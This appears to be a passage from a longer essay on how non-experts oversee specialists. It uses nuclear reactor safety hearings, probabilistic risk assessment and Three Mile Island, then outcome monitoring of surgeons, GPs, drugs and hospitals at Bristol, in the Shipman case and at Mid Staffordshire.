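Size matters because of *decay heat*. When a reactor shuts down, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, enough to melt the core if the cooling water drains away. In the early, smaller plants, experts were confident that the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, would hold even if the core melted through its steel vessel. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts that reviewed every licence application, was the first to doubt this for larger plants. Larger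 cores gave off more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. An NRC timeline dates the first discussion of the problem to July 1966, over proposed reactors at Indian Point in New York and Dresden in Illinois. At the committee's urging, the AEC set up a task force, which reported in October 1967 that a core melt was improbable but that molten fuel could escape from the containment building if emergency cooling failed.

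Until then, a mistake about cooling might have ruined a plant, but the containment building would have protected the neighbours. Now one failure could defeat both the cooling and the containment, and the neighbours' safety depended on an emergency cooling system that no large reactor had ever needed. Inspectors could test a containment building by pumping in air and measuring how much leaked out, but for emergency cooling they had to rely mainly on computer programs that simulated water and steam in a reactor with a broken pipe.

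The AEC had planned a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but the project was repeatedly delayed, partly because the AEC diverted safety money to a new type of reactor, the fast breeder. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model with a core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

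The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that a real system would fail. But the computer programs had not predicted the result, and the AEC was using such programs to decide whether plants were safe. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public, and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

In June 1971 the AEC issued "interim acceptance criteria", limits that calculations had to show a plant's emergency cooling would meet. An internal task force had drafted them in a few weeks. The fullest account of what followed is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a republished chapter from the 1970s that sides with the AEC's challengers. According to the chapter, every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet the new limits. The NRC's historians write that some plants would have had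 to run at lower power.

The challengers came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One was Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties who had never studied physics at college. Another, Henry Kendall, was an MIT physicist who later admitted that in 1971 he had been unsure of even the basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor. They reasoned that the AEC's case was only as strong as its weakest part, so they looked for that part instead of trying to match the AEC's knowledge of reactors.

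They found a good candidate in the assumption that the core would keep its shape during an accident. In experiments at the AEC's own Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swollen, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the permitted peak. The AEC had cancelled funding for those experiments in June 1971, the month it issued the criteria.

To avoid arguing the point again at every plant, the AEC held a national hearing, which began in January 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the parties as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, which their own organisation advised on technical matters. After the coalition threatened a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act,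 the AEC released many internal memos.

These memos showed that the AEC's experts disagreed with each other. Weeks before the criteria came out, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that studied system performance, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had told the task force that nobody could predict emergency cooling well enough to base plant licenses on the predictions. On the witness stand, Colmar called the criteria "a triumph of hope over reason". By then Rosen had lost his post and become an adviser.

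Myron Cherry, the coalition's lawyer, asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben raised his hand. He explained that cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown if one variable in the programs was 20 percent lower. That difference was within the uncertainty of measurement. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, disagreed. Cherry then asked Hanauer which of the two men understood that subject better, and Hanauer said Lauben did.

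An Oak Ridge metallurgist, P. L. Rittenhouse, testified that many colleagues shared his doubts, and when challenged he read out 28 names. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development and most of its safety research, insisted that the criteria were adequate. When Ford questioned him, Shaw could not name any document he had consulted for his testimony.

Cherry asked who disagreed, who knew most about the disputed point and what the witnesses had read. Any lay overseer can ask these questions without being able to judge a heat-transfer calculation. But what Cherry could learn depended on his access to the experts. The AEC refused to let its advisory committee appear, though Hanauer admitted that the three members who knew most about emergency cooling had voiced concerns. The committee's chairman did later file its sworn written answers, in October 1972 (Siess, 1972). Cherry also depended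 on people willing to risk their jobs. J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, testified that Shaw's office had censored his laboratory's reports, and he later lost his job.

The commissioners issued the final rule in December 1973, largely following the staff proposals in the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The rule cut the highest permitted temperature of the fuel's metal cladding from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and filled some gaps in the required calculations. Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, while the NRC's historians call them small but important. The AEC had already told local licensing boards in autumn 1972, halfway through the hearings, to disregard the issue and proceed with seventeen new plants. A federal appeals court later upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or limit twenty plants over the interim criteria,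 as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records.

The challengers were right that the AEC knew less than it claimed, but probably wrong to fear that emergency cooling would fail in a large pipe break. After years of larger experiments, the NRC concluded in 1988 that the required calculations were very cautious and let companies use more realistic ones. An overseer can show that a safety argument has a gap without learning whether the plant is dangerous.

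### Adding up the ways to melt a core

The AEC's criteria set a standard that reactors had to meet for one accident, a sudden break in a large cooling pipe. They did not cover how likely that accident was, or whether a smaller one was a greater danger. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study to answer these questions with a method now called *probabilistic risk assessment*.

Analysts start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe or a loss of power, and trace forward what happens if each safety system works or fails. This is an *event tree*. To estimate how often a system fails, they work backward through the combinations of faults that could cause the failure, which is a *fault tree*. Every path that ends in damaged fuel is an accident sequence, and the *core damage frequency* is the sum over all the sequences:

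core damage frequency = Σ (frequency of the starting event × probability of each failure that must follow)

The probability of each failure in an accident has to take into account the failures that came before it. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years and has two emergency pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails to start 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year, or once in 100,000 years.

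Now suppose that a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables all the pumps at once, such as a flood or a faulty batch of parts. Then the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 percent, and each pump has a further 0.9 percent chance of failing by itself. Both pumps fail with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.00108, and the core damage frequency is about once in 9,000 years.

| Emergency pumps | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
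|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| Two | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 9,000 years |
| Three | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 10,000 years |

Shared failures therefore make the two-pump plant eleven times as dangerous as the simple sum implies, and a third identical pump would barely help. A different kind of pump, in another room and with its own power supply, might help a great deal. Much the same mathematics applies to the pooled mortgages, which looked safe only on the assumption that borrowers would default independently.

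Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. One occurred in March 1975, the NRC's third month, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. A technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. Cables for several safety systems ran through the same area. The fire burned for over seven hours and almost disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an untestable claim into many smaller ones, some of which can be tested. A regulator can't wait to see whether a core melts once in 9,000 years, but after a few hundred test starts it can tell whether a pump fails about 1 percent of the time. Failures that disable several components at once are rarer, so there is much less data on them. Pump testing also won't reveal an accident sequence that the analysts never thought of.

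### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the AEC's study with help from its staff. The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Since most melts would release little radioactivity, the estimated risk to the public was far smaller. The NRC's press release put the yearly chance of a person living near a plant dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion. The NRC's chairman called the study "soundly based and impressive".

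Critics in Congress doubted this, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. The panel included earlier critics and defenders. Its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised the method and the effort. But the panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it was certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. There was often too little data, common-cause failures were hard to quantify, and some of the statistical methods were wrong. The panel also found the calculations so hard to follow that proper outside review was almost impossible.

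Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors, with no core melts. That record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a core-melt rate above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate was 200 times lower, and the support for going below 1 in 100 came from calculation and judgment. Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate well below the limit set by experience.

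Supporters and critics of nuclear power disagreed about the size of the risk, but both thought that the margins of error in Rasmussen's study were too narrow. On the supporters' side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the electricity industry, argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

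Policymakers mostly read the study's executive summary. Lewis's panel said the summary described the study poorly and included too little about uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commissioners said they no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. They still wanted the NRC to use the method more widely. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

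This distinction was sensible. If analysts overestimate the reliability of every pump by the same factor, the total will be wrong, but a comparison between two designs with the same number of pumps may still be right. Someone who cannot check the total can therefore still learn from the ranking, unless one item in it depends on shared failures and another does not.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The emergency cooling system, the subject of those hearings, started as designed. But the control-room instruments confused the operators, who did not realise that the reactor was losing water and reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped,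 out of 66 million in the reactor.

Several people had foreseen this. In September 1977 operators had interrupted emergency cooling in a similar incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Dunn (1978), the manufacturer's head of emergency-cooling analysis, warned in an internal memo, *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, that operators might cut off the water too early in an accident. An NRC inspector raised the same concern within his agency for five months without result. He then went directly to two of the commissioners, who took him seriously, but they met only a week before the accident. An NRC publication had listed the 1977 incident as a "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators did.

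President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician, to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected overall safety. The NRC received huge amounts of information about incidents at plants but had no systematic way of searching it for danger signs. Shortly before the accident, the chief inspector for the damaged reactor had completed an inspection by reading the utility's records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

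The rules for safety analysis had gaps too. Applicants had to show that a plant could survive any single failure, but they did not have to analyse two independent failures at once. A plant with two emergency pumps could easily pass this test even if both pumps often failed. The NRC also concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related", and the utility made the first decision about what to label. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve did not get the label because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve did not get it because the relief valve was in front of it.

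Kemeny's commission thought that the advisory committee on reactor safeguards, the only body outside the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety, was too weak for the job. Its members were part-time, usually met once a month, and relied heavily on the NRC's staff to follow up their concerns. They also tended to stick to their own specialities. In 1976 the committee recommended further study of unlikely accidents before the plant began commercial operation. NRC staff classed this as a "generic" issue, one that affected many plants, so they could license this plant without resolving it, and they did so two years later.

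The committee that had correctly warned about containment in 1966 issued another warning a decade later, with less effect. It had the expertise but could not compel anyone to act. The full safety review also came late, after a utility had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

### Calculated and observed accident rates

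The United States has accumulated about 5,000 reactor-years of commercial nuclear power and had one large core melt. At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 22 percent chance of at least one by now, so the record is consistent with his estimate. But it does little to confirm it, because one melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000.

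Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which his rate would predict one core melt. At least five have occurred: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. If these were independent, the chance of at least five would be about 0.4 percent, and the estimate would look badly wrong. If the Fukushima melts count as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all, the total is three, and the chance of at least three is about 8 percent.

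Defenders of the calculations would also leave out Chernobyl, since Rasmussen's study covered American reactors, while the Soviet reactor had a very different design and no containment building, and its operators had turned off the safety systems. They can also argue that operators and regulators learned from each accident, so the historical average overstates the danger now. But anyone can explain after an accident why it doesn't count, and the next one may also involve a design, a natural disaster or a human error that the analysts treated too lightly. Lewis's panel said in 1978 that it was unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

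I'd be inclined to trust neither the calculated rate nor the observed one to within a factor of several.

Three accidents are too few to settle the matter, and a regulator who has to decide on a licence this year cannot wait for more.

### What the method found

The best argument for probabilistic risk assessment is that it exposed weaknesses in reactors. Rasmussen's team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one common type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Nobody had thought the problem so important before. The affected plants had fixed it by the time Lewis's panel reported, without waiting for an accident or needing an accurate estimate of the total risk.

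The study also drew attention to the kind of accident that later happened at Three Mile Island. The AEC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, human errors and minor disturbances in a plant's operation contributed substantially to the risk. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research or regulation to reflect this.

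The study did not predict the accident itself. It modelled two plants, neither with a reactor from the company that made Three Mile Island's, and it did not identify the confusing instruments that misled the operators there. But a commissioner with no training in reactor physics could have read its list of main contributors and asked how much of the research budget went to each. After the accident, the NRC commissioned studies of small leaks, tightened operator training and set up an office to review incidents at working plants.

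## Counting outcomes instead of judging decisions: surgery, general practice and drug trials

Core melts are too rare to count, but in Britain in the late 1980s, about one in five babies who had open-heart surgery died soon afterwards. Within a few years, a hospital that did these operations had done enough of them to calculate a meaningful death rate, and its board could compare that rate with the national one without knowing how to repair a heart. This is *outcome monitoring*, which means judging specialists by counted results without judging their reasoning.

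The overseer still has to decide what to count, how many bad results to expect and how much bad luck to allow for. Drug regulators can answer these questions best because they can require an experiment.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign consenting patients by chance either to a new drug or to a comparison, often a dummy pill, or placebo. The two groups then differ only by luck and by the treatment. If one group has many more deaths than luck could plausibly explain, the treatment is responsible, whether or not anyone knows how it works. Since 1962 the FDA has required evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, which usually means randomised trials.

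Trials can overturn expert reasoning that an outsider could not have refuted. In the 1980s many American doctors prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks. Irregular beats were a known warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs did suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 trials, so an outsider could see that the doctors were wrong by comparing the death rates.

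The choice of measure mattered a great deal. Earlier studies had counted irregular heartbeats, and by that measure the drugs worked.

Trials can also miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a new drug and none of them has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million users would suffer about a thousand cases. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after it approves them, and sometimes adds a warning or has a drug withdrawn. Outsiders can also count those warnings and withdrawals to judge the FDA.

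### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies had paid the FDA fees in return for quick decisions, and by 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn suspected that reviewers in a hurry would make more mistakes, so that year they compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs.

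The FDA found errors in the data Carpenter's team had used. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five severe warnings, but said that the FDA's own records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, which cover 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent (about 13) later had a severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent (about 11) of 226 other drugs. Because these numbers are so small, correcting a few errors changed the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to one (14 and 3 percent) to three to one.

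Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed up with a larger analysis and found that approvals pile up just before deadlines, and that drugs approved then have more safety problems afterwards. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, which are factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and the drug's safety. For example, reviewers might take longer over a drug whose risks and benefits are finely balanced, and such a drug may be more likely to need a warning later regardless of when they approve it. With cleaned data and more of these factors included, the economists found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and later safety problems.

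The economists worked for the agency being criticized, but that doesn't make their objections wrong. It is easier to believe that deadlines affect the timing of FDA approvals than that they make the approved drugs more dangerous. Nobody has assigned deadlines at random, so the evidence about the FDA's performance is weaker than the evidence it demands from drug companies.

### Children's heart surgery at Bristol

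Hospital boards can rarely assign patients to surgeons at random either, so they have to compare a surgeon's results with the results of similar patients elsewhere.

The best-known case of a hospital that failed to do so is the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the west of England. A public inquiry examined the heart surgery performed there on children between 1984 and 1995. The inquiry's *Final Report* (2001) concluded that from 1991 to 1995, between 30 and 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol than would have died at a typical English unit. Bristol's death rate for babies was probably double the national rate, and differences between the patients did not explain the gap.

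The hospital had plenty of data. Its heart doctors recorded deaths, wrote annual reports and sent figures to a national register, which sent back national totals. The Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry later had its experts work from six main sources, including the surgeons' own logs, and all six had existed at the time. The death rates for babies, which the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry compiled from the unit's reports and tables, looked like this:

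| Period | Bristol | UK, same or latest earlier period |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 26.5% | 21.8% |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% |
| 1989–90 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% |

Bristol operated on few babies each year, so one year's figure could easily mislead, as the good result for 1990 shows. The doctors knew this and pooled results from several years. By 1989 the pooled figures were consistently worse than the national average. James Wisheart, one of the two surgeons, attributed the gap in 1989–90 to a small number of complex operations.

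The annual reports circulated inside the hospital, but nobody had a duty to respond to them. In August 1990 an anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, wrote to John Roylance, who ran the hospital, about its application to become a self-governing trust. Bolsin also wrote that the hospital's death rate for babies was among the highest in the country, but Roylance dealt only with the application. In 1992 the magazine *Private Eye* attacked the unit six times, and a health service official wrote to Roylance on behalf of a worried parent. Wisheart drafted the reply, which indicated that the results were good.

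The hospital's board knew little of this. Its chairman from 1994, Mr McKinlay, told the Inquiry that there was "no tradition or culture" of involving the board in the outcomes of care. He thought this was wrong, but felt he had to be careful in how he tried to change it.

Outside the hospital, each body thought another was monitoring the quality of surgery. The national advisory group that had designated Bristol as a specialist centre for these operations assumed that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were doing it, while the college assumed that the group or the hospital was. When a Welsh professor criticised Bristol's quality in 1986, the group's medical secretary, Norman Halliday, felt unable to pursue it because the professor had attached no evidence. Halliday received Bristol's death rates in 1992, but he told the Inquiry that such figures had no particular value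 without the means to analyse them, and that nobody had told him there was a problem. A 1989 report had already identified Bristol as one of two units with higher mortality than the rest. The college's president recommended that Bristol keep its status and do more operations.

Halliday's group had the numbers and the power to withdraw Bristol's status, but no agreed rule for when a number was bad enough to act on.

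### A running score

Statisticians had developed such rules for weapons factories during the Second World War. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) tried one on the Bristol figures. After every patient, the test compares the possibility that the odds of death are what they should be with the possibility that they have risen by a multiple the overseer chose in advance, such as two. Odds are deaths divided by survivals, so an expected death rate of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Doubling them gives 2 to 9, a death rate of 18.2 percent.

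Each patient changes a running score. *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?* gives the formulas, in which p is the patient's expected chance of dying, R is the multiple, and the logarithms are natural ones:

- a death adds log[R / (1 − p + Rp)]
- a survival adds log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative when R is above 1

These are the logarithms of how much more likely the result is if the odds of death have risen than if they have not. With p at 10 percent and R at 2, each death adds 0.598 and each survival subtracts 0.095, so it takes more than six survivals to cancel one death.

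Next the overseer picks the error rates. To have about a 1 percent chance of wrongly raising an alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real doubling, the overseer raises the alarm when the score reaches log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, and clears the surgeon when it falls to −4.6. If the odds have doubled, the average change per operation is:

0.182 × 0.598 − 0.818 × 0.095 ≈ 0.031

Dividing 4.6 by 0.031 gives about 150 operations. By then about 27 patients will have died, where 15 deaths would have been normal.

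A surgeon with years of good results could build up a very low score, which would delay an alarm if the results got worse. A common variant of the test, the risk-adjusted cusum (short for "cumulative sum"), avoids this by keeping the score at or above zero. But it never finally clears a surgeon, and even a good one will set off a false alarm if monitoring continues long enough.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that their test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 edition of the national register came out, in time to prevent some of the excess deaths. They also applied the test to the results of a team of heart surgeons in London, which did not differ significantly from those expected.

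A simpler method might have worked about as well. In *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001), Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues plotted the results of Bristol and other British hospitals on control charts, which mark the range of results that a stable process should produce by chance. They write that such charts could have justified action in 1987, but on their own charts Bristol was inside the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and crossed them only in 1991–95. Another hospital looked worse than Bristol in the first period, then improved to become one of the best. The Bristol Inquiry required less evidence than the statisticians did, and thought the figures from the late 1980s were enough to justify asking questions.

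A nuclear regulator would have to wait much longer. Suppose the target rate of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the true rate is double that. Each reactor-year then adds an average of only 0.000039 to the score, so an alarm takes about 119,000 reactor-years. The world's 440 or so reactors would take about 270 years to accumulate that many, with about 24 core damage accidents along the way. The alarm in surgery took a similar number of deaths, 27, but surgeons reach that number far sooner.

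Larger changes are easier to detect, but detecting them still takes serious accidents. If the accident rate had risen tenfold and the regulator were testing for a rise of that size, three or four core melts would be enough, and the world's reactors would produce them in about seven years.

### Harold Shipman and the false alarms

Spiegelhalter and colleagues also applied their test to Harold Shipman, a general practitioner (GP) near Manchester who murdered his patients, mostly elderly women, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. A public inquiry confirmed 215 victims and listed another 45 as probable. Police arrested Shipman in 1998. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rates used for comparison.

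Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) describe the earlier date, just before Shipman's 65th murder, in *Shipman's statistical legacy*. They add that he was detectable only in theory, because nobody had death rates for individual GPs. The raw data existed, however, because Shipman signed death certificates for many of his victims. After his conviction, Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed his career for the government, compared the number of certificates Shipman had signed with the number other local GPs had signed. For patients over 64 who died at home or at the practice, Baker estimated 224 excess deaths, almost exactly the number of victims of that age that the inquiry later confirmed. But before the arrest, nobody had the job of making this comparison. According to the Health Foundation, the local bodies responsible for GPs had no monitoring that might have exposed him.

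The inquiry then asked a team at Imperial College London whether routine monitoring of GPs would work. The team had to link several national databases, and the data they needed went back only to 1993. Even after they adjusted for patients' ages, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between GPs. Of the 1,009 GPs in the trial, 12 crossed the alarm threshold between 1993 and 1999. Shipman was one, and some of the others had more extreme results than his. Investigators found that the other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained the deaths.

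The method caught Shipman, but it would also have put 11 apparently innocent doctors under suspicion. At the same rate, the roughly 27,000 GPs in England and Wales would produce about 320 alarms, nearly all of them false. An investigator who had already heard a few hundred innocent explanations might well believe a false one from another mass murderer.

Monitoring has become harder since then. British patients now register with a practice instead of an individual GP, so a murderer's victims would be counted with the deaths of colleagues' patients. Doctors also change practices. With three years of data on practices, the most sensitive tests reliably detect only a doctor who kills about ten patients a year, and who would have killed about 30 by then. These tests also flag at least 15 percent of practices. Examining individual deaths more closely, perhaps by requiring a second doctor to certify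 each one, seems a better way to catch a murderer.

Investigators can also go wrong by starting from a cluster of deaths and asking how unlikely it was. Gill and Fenton (2021) discuss Ben Geen, an English nurse convicted in 2006 of harming patients, some of whom died. His hospital had recorded 18 respiratory arrests in two months. Fenton, working for Geen's defence, calculated that this was very unlikely at that hospital in that period, but very likely in at least one similar hospital in the country within four years. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance is 1 in 5,000 for one hospital in a given two months. Over four years, 200 hospitals have 4,800 such two-month periods between them, so the probability of at least one cluster is 62 percent. This makes the cluster weak evidence of Geen's guilt, though it doesn't show that he was innocent.

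League tables raise false alarms because one hospital always comes last, even when the differences between hospitals could be due to chance. Mohammed and colleagues give the example of nine units for newborn babies, with death rates from 15 to 28 percent. A newspaper could have named the worst unit, but all nine rates were within the range expected by chance, so there were no grounds to single one out.

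The harm done by a false alarm depends on what happens next. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter and Grigg, 2011) distinguishes between rating hospitals, deciding which to inspect, and watching continuously for new problems. If an alarm leads only to an inspection, a hospital that has done nothing wrong loses a few days. A published rating or a police inquiry can do much more harm. Spiegelhalter and Best wanted death rates among GPs' patients used only for screening, with a cautious investigation in several stages before anyone drew conclusions.

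### Sick patients

A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will have more deaths than a colleague who turns them away. The running score allows for this by using a separate p, the estimated chance of death, for each patient. For a patient with an even chance of dying, a death adds only 0.288 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.405. If the estimates of p are right, a good surgeon has no reason to avoid very sick patients.

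But suppose the hospital's records give a patient a 10 percent chance of dying, and the surgeon can see that the real figure is 50 percent. Accepting this patient raises even a good surgeon's score by 0.25 on average, about eight times as much as an ordinary operation by a surgeon whose patients' odds of dying have doubled. The surgeon can protect that score best by finding a reason not to operate. The overseer can't easily object, because the surgeon knows things about the patient that are not in the records.

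Statisticians can allow for unrecorded differences between patients by widening the range of results they treat as normal, as the Imperial team did for GPs. This protects doctors with unusual patients but makes a bad doctor harder to detect. More detailed records would help with both problems, though they cost money and someone has to check them.

Evidence suggests that surgeons avoid the sickest patients when their results become public. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass operations. When Schneider and Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania in 1996, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

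Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate after bypass surgery, adjusted for risk, had fallen by 41 percent in three years. Some surgeons and hospitals probably did improve. But a surgical death rate leaves out patients whom every surgeon refuses, even if they die. Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly heart patients whether or not they had surgery. They found that publishing death rates led surgeons to choose healthier patients and also helped sick patients reach better hospitals. On balance, they found that patients did worse, especially the sickest, at least in the first few years.

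An overseer can copy this approach by counting results for everyone who has the disease, so the specialist does not control who gets counted.

Boards may not need an elaborate expert report to monitor surgical results. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the sequential test to 23,020 bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test raised six alarms at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five cases at two hospitals. Agreement with the state doesn't prove that care at these hospitals was bad, but a board could get a similar warning cheaply from software.

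### Mid Staffordshire

In April 2007 Dr Foster, a company that analyses hospital data, published a hospital guide that gave Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust that ran a hospital in the English town of Stafford, a *standardised mortality ratio* of 127 for 2005–06. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number expected for similar patients, times 100, so Mid Staffordshire had 27 percent more deaths than expected. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) found that the rate had been high for several years and that the trust had not monitored the outcomes of its care until the guide came out.

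The trust set up a group to look into the deaths, but it spent much of its effort checking whether the hospital's clerks had coded patients' illnesses badly. This was reasonable to check, because analysts calculate expected deaths from the recorded illnesses, and a hospital that fails to record them seems to have healthier patients than it does. If a hospital has 127 deaths and better coding raises the expected number from 100 to 120, its ratio drops from 127 to 106 with no change in the number of deaths.

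CHKS, another company that sold hospital comparisons, found that Mid Staffordshire was not unusual on the CHKS indicator, according to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013). CHKS did not claim that poor coding explained the high ratio. But directors who wanted reassurance could choose between two experts' figures, and had no easy way to tell which was better.

Meanwhile Monitor, a regulator that mainly examined hospitals' finances, was deciding whether to give the trust more independence. Its directors, most of whom had a background in finance, questioned the trust's board in December 2007. They pressed hard on costs and productivity, but asked few questions about quality and accepted vague answers to them. The trust's representatives told them that mortality was not a problem. They did not mention a series of official alerts about deaths, or a report in which the Royal College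 of Surgeons had called the surgical division dysfunctional. Monitor approved the trust early in 2008.

The Healthcare Commission, the regulator responsible for quality, had asked the trust to justify its claim about coding. It considered the answer inadequate and began an investigation in March 2008. In all, it received eleven alerts about deaths at the trust, more than it had ever received about any other trust. For adults admitted as emergencies, the mortality ratio was between 127 and 145 in each of the three years the commission studied.

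Most of what the investigators found could be understood without statistics. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients arriving in the emergency department. Some nurses had not learned to read the heart monitors, and staff sometimes turned them off. Patients rang for help to reach the toilet and nobody came. Counting one outcome, waiting time, made care worse. The government had set a target that emergency patients should wait no more than four hours, and doctors left seriously ill people to treat minor cases that were about to exceed it.

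The ratio was a poor guide to whether a hospital had improved. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* points out that in 2009 Dr Foster listed Mid Staffordshire among the five hospitals that had improved most over three years, at about the time the regulator was calling it appalling. The Healthcare Commission noted that coding at the trust had become more accurate since 2007, which may explain part of the apparent improvement.

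An innocent explanation for bad figures may well be true, as it apparently was for the 11 GPs, but a lay board can test it by paying outsiders to recode a sample of records or read the notes of patients who died. The Healthcare Commission read the notes of 30 such patients and found something unsatisfactory in the care of many of them. The trust's board could have ordered the same review in the spring of 2007.

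### What hospital boards pay attention to

Mid Staffordshire's board had unusually bad luck with its hospital, but it was probably about as attentive as many other boards. Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed more than 700 chairs of American hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care*. Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities, and few reported any training in it. O'Reilly (2009) reported when the results first came out that only 44 percent of boards made quality one of their two main criteria for judging the hospital's chief executive.

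Jha and Epstein later repeated the survey in England, where 132 of 171 board chairs replied. English chairs spent a larger share of their time on quality than American chairs did. According to Becker's Hospital Review, nearly a third of English chairs said that their board members had substantial experience in it, against 19 percent in the United States. But in both countries chairs greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were.

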